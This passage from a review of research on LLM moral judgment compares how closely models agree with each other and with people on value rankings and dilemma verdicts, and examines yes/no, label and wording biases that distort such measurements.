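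Much of the contrast may come from how many questions people and models answered. Each person answered about 107. If someone picks the action for a given value 10% of the time, the standard error after 107 answers is 2.9 percentage points, so two people with identical values would typically get results about four points apart on each value by chance. Nine of the ten models answered 75,000 queries each, which reduces the standard error to about 0.1 points. People were also less consistent, giving the same answer to a repeated question only 69% of the time. Real differences between people surely account for part of the range, since chance alone would be unlikely to produce a correlation of −0.79, but the figures don't show how large a part.

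Averaging the 47 people's profiles removes both noise and individual differences, and the result correlates with the average model profile at 0.99. So, on average, the models rank the ten values in nearly the same order as the people do.

The ranking that people and models share may reflect the options they were given more than their values. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5, two of the ten models tested, wrote the action representing each value. If their action for "power" usually sounds like worse advice than their action for "security", everyone will tend to avoid it, whether or not they care about power. This would explain the shared ranking and fit the weak link between choices and declared values. Huang and colleagues gave both groups a standard questionnaire that asks respondents how much they resemble the people in 40 short portraits, each of whom cares about something different. People's answers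 correlated at only 0.41 with the values represented by the actions they chose, and models' answers at 0.32.

The models agreed less closely on the questionnaire. Most pairs correlated above 0.85, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not an outlier on the Reddit questions, averaged only 0.70 with the others.

These figures are correlations of profiles, so they leave out individual verdicts and the strength of preferences. Leaving out strength matters because Huang and colleagues note that models favour and avoid the same values as people do, and differ mainly in doing so more strongly.

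### A shared core or several

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same ten values but a different method, and measured distances instead of correlations. The researchers gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of opinions on religion, politics, economics and society, which about 95,000 people had answered. Each model answered every question in 625 imagined settings that differed in, for example, economic pressure and social norms. The researchers marked each question as counting for a value, against it, or not at all, and combined the answers into a profile of ten numbers.

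They then drew a two-dimensional map of all the profiles. People's profiles spread over a broad area, while those of the leading models formed tight clusters at its edge or outside it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that advanced models share a "highly concentrated, idealized value core". They suggest that pretraining texts and human feedback both favour values that people describe in positive terms.

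The method they used for the map tends to keep similar profiles together, but it doesn't preserve longer distances, so the map is poor evidence of how close the clusters are. The paper's main table is more informative because it gives distances in the original ten dimensions. These are from the average of all the human respondents:

| Model | Developer | Distance from the human average |
|---|---|---|
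| Doubao 1.5 | ByteDance | 0.536 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.608 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.643 |
| DeepSeek Chat | DeepSeek | 0.920 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 0.945 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 0.974 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 1.505 |

The corresponding figure for people is 0.527, so Doubao is about as far out as a typical person and Gemini is nearly three times as far. Two models at such different distances can't be close to each other. If $H$ is the human average, the triangle inequality gives a minimum:

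$$d(\text{Gemini}, \text{Doubao}) \ge d(\text{Gemini}, H) - d(\text{Doubao}, H) = 1.505 - 0.536 = 0.969$$

For comparison, the two most different national populations in the survey are 0.484 apart. That measure also counts differences in spread, so the countries' average profiles are at most this far apart. Gemini and Doubao therefore differ at least twice as much as the average profiles of any two countries. Gemini is an outlier, as it was on Huang and colleagues' questionnaire, but the claim still fails without it, because GPT-4o-mini is 1.138 from the human average and so at least 0.6 from Doubao.

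In the table, nine of the 12 models that the researchers class as closed are closest to the same type of survey respondent, one who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Six of those nine are OpenAI's, so this cluster looks more like Kirgis's finding that models group by developer than like a core common to all models.

Zhang and colleagues have better evidence for a different kind of narrowness. When a single model is asked the same questions in many settings, its answers vary less than those of different people in one country. For 11 of 21 models, the answers vary less than those of any national population in the survey. But this measures variation within each model, and models that each give very uniform answers could still disagree with one another.

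The researchers also say that larger models have a denser core, but their table doesn't consistently support this. Among Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, the spread of answers falls from 0.210 at 3 billion parameters to 0.069 at 14 billion, but among Tencent's Hunyuan models it rises from 0.106 at 4 billion to 0.181 at 7 billion. Distance from the human average has no clear relationship with size either. In the Qwen 2.5 family it is 0.696 at 3 billion parameters, 0.909 at 7 billion and 0.766 at 14 billion, while GPT-4o is closer to the human average than the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

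### Verdicts on clear and disputed cases

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared models' verdicts on individual questions instead of their profiles. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5) judged 100 scenarios that Madur wrote, including trolley problems, breaches of loyalty and authority, and policy dilemmas. Each model answered three times, and Madur used the majority verdict.

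Krippendorff's alpha across the five models was 0.78, well above chance. All five gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios. For instance, they all approved of diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five. On the other 21, alpha was only 0.08. Most of these were questions on which philosophers also disagree, such as pushing someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley, torturing a terrorist to find a bomb, and editing the genes of embryos.

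Madur sorted the scenarios by whether the models agreed, so some of the contrast between almost perfect agreement on easy questions and very little on hard ones is automatic, as the paper acknowledges. Alpha is 1 by definition in the group where all the models agreed, and it had to be low in the disputed group. Five models form ten pairs. If one model dissents, six pairs still agree, and if the models split three to two, four pairs agree. Average agreement in the disputed group therefore had to fall between 40% and 60%, and alpha could not have been higher than about 0.2, whatever the scenarios were about.

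On average, 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed on each of the 21 disputed scenarios. This works out to a single dissenting model in 15 scenarios and a three-to-two split in the other six. Across all 100 scenarios, two models picked at random gave the same verdict about 90% of the time. Some of this agreement may be due to memory. As Madur points out, many of the scenarios come from famous examples, and the models have almost certainly read the standard answers.

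### What reasoning mode changed

Madur then asked the same models the same questions in reasoning mode. On the 21 disputed scenarios, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7. Agreement increased on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. This suggests that reasoning makes models agree more on hard questions, which would be relevant to the idea that better reasoners converge.

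The evidence is fragile, though. The rise has a p-value of 0.026, but the paper makes about 20 comparisons, and Madur says the result would not remain significant after correcting for them. Alpha on the disputed scenarios rose from 0.08 to 0.23, but the 95% confidence interval for the change (−0.05 to 0.36) includes zero.

A statistical correction also wouldn't remove the effect of selecting these scenarios for disagreement. Some of the lone dissenters may have dissented by chance and might join the majority on a second attempt, with or without reasoning, which would raise agreement in the disputed group. Agreement in the unanimous group could only fall, and four of those scenarios gained a dissenter in reasoning mode. Across all the scenarios, alpha barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.79. To separate the effect of reasoning from this selection effect, a researcher would have to rerun the models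 without reasoning and measure how much agreement on the disputed scenarios rises.

"Reasoning mode" also differed from model to model. On average, Claude wrote 33 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning per question, and Qwen wrote 2,639. Across the five models, reasoning reversed between 1% and 9% of verdicts. It more often changed the ethical theory a model cited as the basis for its verdict, which matters for the later comparison of reasons.

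The study also includes two smaller tests of consistency. For ten pairs of scenarios that differed only in wording, every model gave the same verdict on both versions in at least nine pairs, with or without reasoning. This result is encouraging but imprecise, because the margin of error with ten pairs is about 20 percentage points. Another ten scenarios came in three versions that differed in details such as a person's race, religion or age. DeepSeek's verdict varied between versions in three of the ten scenarios without reasoning and in one with reasoning. GPT-5.5 and Qwen each improved from two to one, while Claude and Gemini each stayed at one.

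### Unusual dilemmas and everyday advice

One way to get around famous examples is to use strange ones. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models from six developers 27 "absurd" versions of the trolley problem, involving lobsters, bribes and sentient robots. Their table has 15 columns of verdicts, because some models appear both with and without reasoning, and all 15 match on 11 of the 27 dilemmas. Every model would divert the trolley to save five people, even if that meant killing one person, destroying the *Mona Lisa*, or ending its own life. On a dilemma about five sentient robots, the verdicts split eight to seven in favor of pulling the lever.

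In that table, two entries picked at random agree on about 78% of the dilemmas, compared with about 90% in Madur's study. The models and questions differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the idea that models agree less on unfamiliar questions.

Ding and colleagues also told the models to answer from the standpoint of various ethical views. Averaged over models and dilemmas, the models chose to pull the lever 82% of the time under utilitarianism and 31% of the time under loyalty to family. So a short instruction can change a model's verdicts substantially, and models that agree under one prompt may disagree under another. The study's comparisons with people are less reliable, because it gives public support for sacrificing oneself as 38% in one part of the paper and 82% in another.

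Models can also agree on a trade-off that has no standard answer. Chen, Choi and colleagues (*Growth First, Care Second?*, 2026) collected 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums, each with two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped these 2,288 values under four headings. They then asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose between the options. When the values behind the two options fell under different headings, all three models tended to favour exploration and growth over benevolence and connection in every forum.

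Chen and colleagues worry that such advice could push many people in the same direction. That concern applies even if the models are right, and even if their shared leaning doesn't lead to the same advice on every dilemma.

### Which studies varied scale

Models from different developers appear to agree most on the coarsest measures. They rank broad values in nearly the same order, at least when the same written options represent those values. They usually give the same verdict on familiar moral questions but split more often on contested or unfamiliar ones. They differ a great deal on measures that account for how strongly a model holds each value, such as Zhang and colleagues' distances. Most of this evidence compares leading models at one point in time, so it can't show whether models are converging.

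| Study | What researchers compared | Agreement between models | Comparison by scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Utilities for 500 outcomes | Rises with capability | Yes, by MMLU score |
| Huang and colleagues | Order of ten values | Correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Strength of ten values | Large gaps between developers | Several sizes, no consistent trend |
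| Madur | Verdicts on 100 scenarios | About 90% of pairs | No |
| Ding and colleagues | Verdicts on 27 dilemmas | About 78% of pairs | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Preference among four groups of values | Same leaning in three models | No |

This leaves Mazeika and colleagues' result as the main evidence in this group that agreement between models grows with scale, and it concerns preferences that are often not moral. They also ordered the models by MMLU score, which reflects other differences besides size. For example, their list includes Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, which differ in training as well as in capability.

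The same list would allow a cleaner test, because it includes seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and three Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion. A researcher could keep only the outcomes with moral content, correct for noise in each model's answers, and check whether agreement between Qwen and Gemma models increases with size. If it did, the increase would be harder to attribute to newer training methods or steadier answers.

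## Testing whether a model gives the same verdict when a question is reworded

When researchers compare models with people or with each other, they usually infer a model's moral view from its answer to one wording of a question. This works only if the model would give the same verdict under another wording. If a model says in one conversation that Nina was wrong to cancel her neighbour's drive, and in another that it was acceptable, whether the researcher finds that it agrees with people will depend on which wording was used. Researchers therefore have to test consistency before making the other comparisons.

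### Five ways to ask the same thing again

Researchers test consistency in at least five ways:

- *Repeated sampling* puts the identical question to the model several times. Models choose their words partly at random, to a degree set by a number called the temperature, so the answer can vary even when the question doesn't.
- *Paraphrase* changes the words and keeps the meaning, so that Nina "calls off the lift" instead of "cancelling the drive".
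- *Reversing the question* replaces "Was it wrong?" with "Was it acceptable?". A consistent model now has to change its answer from "yes" to "no".
- *Changing the answer order* offers "no or yes" instead of "yes or no".
- *Changing the answer labels* calls the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of, say, "Case 1" and "Case 2".

A model that answers "no" to everything passes all of these tests except the one that reverses the question. Recent models rarely changed their verdicts on Madur's ten pairs of reworded scenarios, but that consistency could come from a bias towards one answer. MoralChoice (2023), a collection of moral scenarios, and SaGE (2024), a measure of moral consistency, were early attempts to test models on more than one form of a question.

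### Models that answer "no" either way

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. Their first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people on dilemmas that set self-interest against the greater good. On dilemmas that set a cost-benefit calculation against a moral rule, the models showed a stronger *omission bias* than people did, meaning they usually endorsed doing nothing over acting.

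A model's apparent preference for inaction could reflect a bias against acting or just a bias toward answering "no", because doing nothing often goes with "no". In a preprint, Cheung and colleagues separated the two by rewording the questions. The news site 404 Media illustrates the method with someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. "Do you leave the call to help?" and "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" offer the same two options, but "no" means staying in the first case and helping in the second. The models tended to answer "no" to both kinds of question, so their advice depended on the wording. GPT-4o was an exception, and people showed no such tendency.

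Only the bias towards "no" is an inconsistency. A person can consistently believe, as many philosophers do, that doing harm is worse than allowing it. But nobody can sensibly hold that one should neither leave the call nor stay on it. The models may have copied omission bias from humans, but that doesn't explain their bias towards "no", which the people in the study didn't share. The models that 404 Media lists (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5) are now old, so newer ones need their own test.

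### Moral Machine choices that follow the label

Labels also affect models' verdicts, including in the driverless-car dilemmas that provide the main evidence that larger models agree more with people. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-ran part of *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024), a precursor of Takemoto's scaling study. Takemoto had reported that models, like people, broadly favour saving humans over pets and many over few.

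Oh and Demberg first found that the program generating the scenarios distributed characters unevenly between the two options. In scenarios with humans on one side and pets on the other, choosing "Case 1" saved the pets about 75% of the time. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to prefer pets, with an effect of −0.5. It would also seem to prefer old people to young people and men to women. Oh and Demberg rewrote the program so that each kind of character was equally likely to appear on either side.

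Four open models received the same choices, based on balanced scenarios, in 16 forms. Some forms swapped the labels or the order of the two cases. Others changed only the punctuation between sections, turned the closing instruction into a question, or asked which case was better "for you" instead of "for autonomous driving". One told the model never to begin its answer with "I", to prevent refusals. Each form appeared once with "Case 1" and "Case 2" and once with "(A)" and "(B)".

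| Model | Parameters | Choices changed, "Case" labels (%) | Choices changed, letter labels (%) | Same choice in all 16 forms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 48 | 58 | 0 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 20 | 41 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 34 | 42 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 16 | 25 | 12.6 |

The middle columns show the average share of choices that changed from the original prompt. Mistral changed only 10% of its choices when the labels were swapped but 78% when the two cases changed places, so its choices depended largely on the layout.

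The last column is a harsh measure. If each new form changed a fifth of a model's choices, roughly the average for Llama 3.1, and the changes were independent, the model would make the same choice in all 16 forms only 3.5% of the time ($0.8^{15}$). Llama 3.1 did so 12.6% of the time, so it must have answered some scenarios fairly consistently. It was most consistent on saving more lives and on saving humans over pets. Some choices would also have changed even on an identical prompt, because the temperature was 0.6.

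Oh and Demberg conclude that the models can't reason morally about dilemmas. This seems right for Llama 2, whose answers mostly followed the labels, but too strong for Llama 3.1. They also tested the models on scenarios with an obvious answer, where one case killed the characters and the other spared them. The models chose accurately in every form of the question, so they could follow the instructions but lacked a consistent way of choosing when considerations conflicted.

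These results suggest another explanation for the finding that larger models are closer to people. In balanced scenarios, a model that chooses by label is about 1.1 from the human average, like one that flips a coin. A larger model will move closer just by attending to the cases, so part of the increase in agreement with people may come from greater consistency. The distortion is worse if the scenarios are unbalanced. With the original program, a model that always answered "Case 1" would be about 1.6 from people counting only six of the factors, which is further than a model that flipped a coin.

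### Separating the stance from the form of the answer

When a model answers "no" to both a question and its reverse, the cause is hard to identify. "Yes" is a judgment, a word, and usually the option printed first, and a model could be drawn to or away from any of these. Haonan Huang (2026) designed tests to separate these effects in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. Huang put 20 established dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using different reasoning settings for a total of 23 configurations. The study made about 1.35 million calls, each in a fresh conversation. The dilemmas covered topics such as sacrificing one person for others, redistribution and assisted dying, and each offered one option that followed a cost-benefit calculation and one that followed a moral rule. The main analysis used 18 of the dilemmas because the other two, both about vets, triggered refusals.

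Huang needed a measure of each model's view that didn't rely on yes/no answers, and used ratings. The models rated how acceptable each option was in 24 forms, which varied the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), its direction, and the wording. With the ratings converted to run from 0 to 1, the stance is

$$\theta = \bar{a}_{\text{cost-benefit}} - \bar{a}_{\text{rule}}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average rating of an option. A model that rates the cost-benefit option 0.7 and the rule option 0.3 has a stance of 0.4. A stance of 1 would mean complete support for the cost-benefit option and −1 complete support for the rule. The equivalent forms produced similar stances, with a typical spread of 0.10 to 0.21 depending on the configuration.

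The yes/no questions came in pairs, such as "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?". Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model endorses the cost-benefit option when endorsing it means saying "yes", and $p_-$ the probability that it endorses the same option when this means saying "no". Then

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

The number $z$ estimates the stance, and $b$ estimates the pull towards either word. The two can be separated because the stance affects both probabilities alike, while the pull raises one and lowers the other.

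Suppose a model says "yes" to "Do you approve?" 30% of the time ($p_+ = 0.3$) and "no" to "Do you oppose?" 90% of the time ($p_- = 0.9$). Its stance is 0.3 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.2, slightly in favour of the cost-benefit option, and its bias is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, a strong tendency to say "no". A researcher who asked only whether the model approves would conclude that it favours the rule, while one who asked only whether it opposes would find strong support for the cost-benefit option.

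Such biases can also make models that share a view give different answers. A second model with the same stance of 0.2 but a bias of +0.6 would answer "yes" to "Do you approve?" 90% of the time. If the two models answer independently, they will agree in only 34% of cases (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1). Without the biases, both would answer "yes" 60% of the time, and they would agree in 52% of cases.

To separate the word from its position, Huang also reversed the order in which "yes" and "no" appeared. Let $d_{\text{yes}}$ be the bias when "yes" comes first and $d_{\text{no}}$ the bias when "no" comes first. A pull towards a word stays the same when the order changes, while a pull towards a position changes sign, so

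$$b_{\text{word}} = \frac{d_{\text{yes}} + d_{\text{no}}}{2}, \qquad b_{\text{position}} = \frac{d_{\text{yes}} - d_{\text{no}}}{2}$$

Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a total bias of −0.91 when "yes" came first. Of this, −0.70 was a bias towards the word "no" and −0.21 was a bias towards whichever option came last. When "no" came first, the two biases partly cancelled out, and the total was −0.49.

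Even after this, a model may still be biased towards affirming whatever the question proposes, whichever words express the affirmation. To detect this, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as "A" and "B", and varied which label stood for the affirmative answer, which label came first, and whether the question was about approving or opposing. Huang calls any remaining pull towards the affirmative answer *verdict attachment*. The table shows results for three models without reasoning. Negative numbers mean a pull towards "no", the last option or the negative verdict.

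| Model | Overall yes/no bias | Due to the word | Due to the position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | 0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

Luna has the largest verdict attachment of any model. The attachment appeared with every set of labels and at every reasoning setting, ranging from 0.16 to 0.42. Yet an ordinary test that reversed the question would rank Luna among the most consistent models and Sonnet 4.5 as the least consistent. Perhaps a bias against the word "yes" cancels Luna's bias toward affirmative verdicts when "yes" is the affirmative verdict. Or Luna may respond differently to letters and symbols than to words, in which case the verdict attachment wouldn't carry over to ordinary yes/no questions.

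Every configuration had at least one bias whose 95% interval excluded zero. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Huang made about a dozen estimates for each configuration without correcting for multiple comparisons. If the estimates were independent, nearly half of unbiased configurations would show at least one such result by chance. But chance can't plausibly explain a bias of −0.70 or 0.42.

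### Why decisive models look consistent

The biases had little effect on dilemmas where a model leaned clearly to one side. They showed up near a tie. Huang captured this with a simple model:

$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and $m$ is the model's susceptibility to the form of the question. The number $s$ shows how gradually the model's answers change as its stance changes, so a small $s$ means a decisive model. If $m$ and $s$ are both 0.2, the two probabilities are 73% and 27% on a dilemma where the stance is 0, a bias of 0.46. On a dilemma where the stance is 0.8, they are 99% and 95%, and the bias falls to 0.04, although $m$ is the same.

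A low measured bias can therefore have several causes. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini was close to a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed little bias, so it was robust. Gemini 3 Flash was near a tie on only three, and the fit found two large biases that offset each other. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was so decisive that the data couldn't show how susceptible it was. If larger models are more decisive, they could look more consistent on a fixed set of questions without being any less sensitive to how the questions are asked.

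Reasoning often reduced bias, but not every kind. It reduced overall yes/no bias by 0.70 in Sonnet 4.5 and by 0.28 in Opus 5. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning almost eliminated the pull towards a position but left the pull towards a word. Luna's overall bias stayed near zero, while its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22. Models also don't always reason when asked to. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning in 96.5% of calls.

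Huang also removed the answer options. Models in 21 of the configurations described in their own words what they would do, and other models classified their decisions. Judge models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had classified, and never assigned an answer to opposite sides. The stances measured this way correlated at about 0.87 with both the rated stances and the balanced yes/no answers ($z$). So most of these models seem to have a fairly stable leaning on each dilemma, which a single yes/no question can hide. This doesn't show that the leaning rests on good reasons. The dilemmas are also well known, and Huang changed the form of the question but not the story.

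### A difference between models that mostly disappeared

One apparent trend in models' moral judgments came from a badly worded prompt. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave far more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which has no reasoning mode, and asked whether smarter models were turning utilitarian. In their prompt, they assumed that the model knew the trolley problem, asked "Should I pull the lever?", and required a yes or no. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the study with four OpenAI models. He also tried reversing the answer order, describing the scenario in full, and asking whether pulling the lever is "morally permissible". The table shows how often each model said "yes" to pulling the lever in 100 attempts per prompt.

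| Model | Original (%) | Reversed order (%) | Full description (%) | "Morally permissible" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |

On the original prompt, GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer 69% of the time. When Himmelreich instead described the scenario or asked whether the action was permissible, GPT-4o answered "yes" almost every time, and the difference between the models disappeared. The original prompt did not separate moral judgment from reluctance to give advice.

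The convergence in the last two columns is less impressive than it looks, though. GPT-4o-mini also answered "yes" when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its answers are weak evidence of its moral judgment about the trolley case. And "Is it permissible?" is not quite a rewording of "Should I?", since an act can be permissible without being what one should do. This could explain why GPT-4o-mini answered in 92% of attempts that it is permissible to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, but answered in at most 7% that one should push him.

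On the footbridge dilemma, part of the original difference remained. With a full description, o3-mini favoured pushing in 71% of attempts and o3 in 43%, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never did. With the original prompt, o3-mini and o3 mostly refused or said "no". Reasoning models may therefore be more willing to endorse sacrifice in some cases, but testing with the original prompt alone would have shown almost none of this.

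Even an identical prompt gave different results over time. GPT-4o said "yes" to the original trolley question 30% of the time on March 5, 2026, and 14% nine days later, though the version number hadn't changed. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or in other software around the model. Researchers who test an old model and a new one on different dates could mistake such a change for an effect of scale.

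### Whether larger models are more consistent

Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was clearly more consistent than the smaller models that Oh and Demberg tested, but it was also the newest of the four. Huang found that the biases did not consistently rise or fall with model size or release date. Haiku 4.5 and the larger Sonnet 4.5 had similar problems, and some of the newest models had the largest verdict attachment.

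These findings are compatible. All the models Huang tested are far more capable than Llama 2, so a gain that occurs mainly among weak models wouldn't appear when comparing them. Their developers also don't disclose their sizes, so product tiers, such as Haiku and Opus, are the only rough guide to scale.

Most of the other evidence on scale comes from studies of preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found fewer preference cycles in more capable models, but their questions were hypothetical. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead gave 20 models from ten developers pairs of tasks and made them start on the one they chose. One experiment used Quora-style questions, and another used work tasks from GDPval, a set of assignments from 44 occupations.

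On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycles. Part of the trend came from weak models that tended to pick whichever option came first or last, which creates cycles because the options were in random order. Without the most affected models, the correlation on the Quora questions was −0.60, but on the work tasks it was only −0.25 and no longer statistically significant. Wang and colleagues prefer the full results, because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for measuring coherence, but as in Mazeika and colleagues' study, some of the improvement may then come from models considering both options and not from more orderly values.

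Agreement between models also depended on the task. The models' rankings of ten types of question had a median correlation of 0.79, while their rankings of nine industries by the appeal of the work correlated at only about 0.5 to 0.6. A few pairs of models showed no agreement about the industries. On the work tasks, strong models tended to agree with each other, and so did weak models. This pattern would be unexpected if all models were changing in the same way but at different speeds.

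The models were choosing what to work on, so these results don't directly concern moral verdicts. The tasks that all 20 models tended to avoid included answering questions that called for an ethical judgment.

### Coherent preferences, stable verdicts and matching actions

A model's verdicts can contain few cycles and still change when a question is reworded. Suppose that a model, when asked which of two acts is worse, ranks lying, promise-breaking and theft from least to most wrong. If it picks the same act from each pair when asked which is better, its ranking is reversed. Its choices are *transitive* (free of cycles) in each wording, but it contradicts itself on every pair. A model can also pass any test of rewording without having a coherent ranking, for example if in every wording it judges lying worse than theft, theft worse than promise-breaking, and promise-breaking worse than lying.

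Asking for numbers tests a model's consistency more strictly than asking for rankings. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a traveller or tenant. They asked either for the most that person would pay for an item, in dollars, or for the price change that would make the person indifferent between two offers. Suppose a model says that a person would pay at most $500 for flight A and $450 for flight B. If A costs $400 and B costs $300, A is $100 below the person's maximum and B is $150 below, so B's price should have to rise by $50 to make the person indifferent. The answers count as consistent if the model's direct estimates of that price change also average $50.

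For each of the six models, no single set of dollar values could fit all the answers. The typical error was 2% to 6% of the listed price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels. In 2% to 12.5% of the comparisons, depending on the model, the two methods reliably favoured opposite offers. Claude Opus 4.8 had the most reversals, six out of 48, although it was among the most accurate models on hotels. The study doesn't test for an effect of scale and has no human comparison, and people are also inconsistent about what they would pay. Because it concerns prices, it can't show that moral verdicts are unstable. But it does show that even recent models can give inconsistent numbers, which matters for claims such as Mazeika and colleagues' estimate of how GPT-4o trades American lives against Japanese ones.

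Coherent preferences also don't necessarily affect what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models had orderly preferences about outcomes such as saving lives in various countries or adopting certain policies. A utility function fitted to some of the choices predicted the rest with 94% accuracy. The researchers then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low.

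Judge models, which weren't told about the prizes, chose the entry written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, about what chance would give. The writing models could do better, since entries written with an added appeal for greater effort won 76.8% of the time. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no prize mentioned. So some moral content affected their work, but the finer rankings the researchers had measured did not.

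This is evidence that such preferences don't work as incentives, at least for the quality of writing. It is weaker evidence that models' actions conflict with their moral judgments, because a conscientious translator might do equally good work whichever charity benefited. A more direct test would give a model control of Nina's calendar, have her ask it to cancel the hospital drive, and check whether it raises the same objection as when a researcher asks about the case.

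## Comparing the reasons models and people give

Machidon and colleagues asked three people and seven models whether a driver's excuse was reasonable. When asked, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" the driver replies, "No because I stole this car." All ten rejected the excuse. Two of the three people classed it as irrelevant, presumably because stealing a car has no bearing on whether one owes the toll, while all seven models classed it as morally wrong.

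A study that recorded only verdicts would count this as complete agreement. But suppose the driver says instead, "No, because I borrowed this car from my sister." Anyone who rejected the first excuse as irrelevant to the toll should reject this one for the same reason, but someone who rejected the first because theft is wrong has no such reason to reject the second. Some researchers also compare rationales, because agreement on old cases doesn't reliably predict agreement on new ones if the reasons differ.

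### Similar verdicts, partly different principles

Machidon and colleagues measured how closely models agreed with people and with each other, in both verdicts and rationales. They chose 500 items from the ETHICS test, 100 from each of its five parts, and left out items that a reader could settle without moral thought, for instance from the wording alone. Each item had three annotators, whose backgrounds were broadly Central European. The study tested three leading models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) and four open ones (two sizes of Gemma and two of GaMS, a Slovene-centred family built on Gemma).

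The three leading models matched the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of items, while two annotators agreed with each other on 88.1%. These similar figures don't show that models are as close to people as people are to one another, because agreeing with a majority is easier than agreeing with an individual. If any two of three annotators agree 88.1% of the time on a two-way choice, all three must agree on about 82% of items and split two to one on the rest. Each annotator then matches the majority about 94% of the time, partly because their own vote counts toward it. The kappas, about 0.85 between models and the majority and 0.755 among people, aren't comparable either, because they imply chance agreement of about 22% and 51% respectively.

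The leading models agreed with one another on 91.2% of items, which is more than their agreement with people can explain. If each model independently disagreed with the human majority on about 11% of items, two models would agree with each other only about 80% of the time. To reach 91.2%, the second model must disagree with the majority on about 60% of the items where the first does. Some of these may be items where the human majority was only two to one, but the models still have something in common besides their agreement with people.

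The effect of size was uneven. The table shows the percentage of items on which each open model matched the majority.

| Part of the test | Gemma 12B | Gemma 27B | GaMS 12B | GaMS 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 91.0 | 92.0 | 80.0 | 88.0 |
| Duty | 81.6 | 88.8 | 80.6 | 73.5 |
| Justice | 81.0 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
| Well-being | 50.5 | 87.9 | 77.8 | 78.8 |
| Virtue | 88.0 | 88.0 | 85.0 | 86.9 |
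| All items | 78.5 | 85.9 | 79.9 | 80.0 |

Gemma's overall gain of 7.4 percentage points comes entirely from the items on well-being, where the model chooses the better of two options. The smaller model scored at chance on these items, so it may have had trouble with the format rather than the moral judgment. On the other four parts, the two Gemma models average 85.4% and 85.5%. GaMS did not improve overall, and the names GaMS3-12B and GaMS-27B suggest that the two sizes belong to different generations. Each part has about 100 items, so chance could produce most of the smaller differences.

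For commonsense items, annotators and models chose their reasons from the list of ten moral principles described earlier. For duty items, they also picked one main ground for their verdict on the excuse, such as "irrelevant" or "morally wrong". Justice items had their own list, with options such as "deserved". In the next table, the rows on principles give the Jaccard overlap, and the other two rows give the share of cases in which annotators and models chose the same ground.

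| Rationale | Between people | Between leading models | Between open models | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense items | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.566 | 0.350 |
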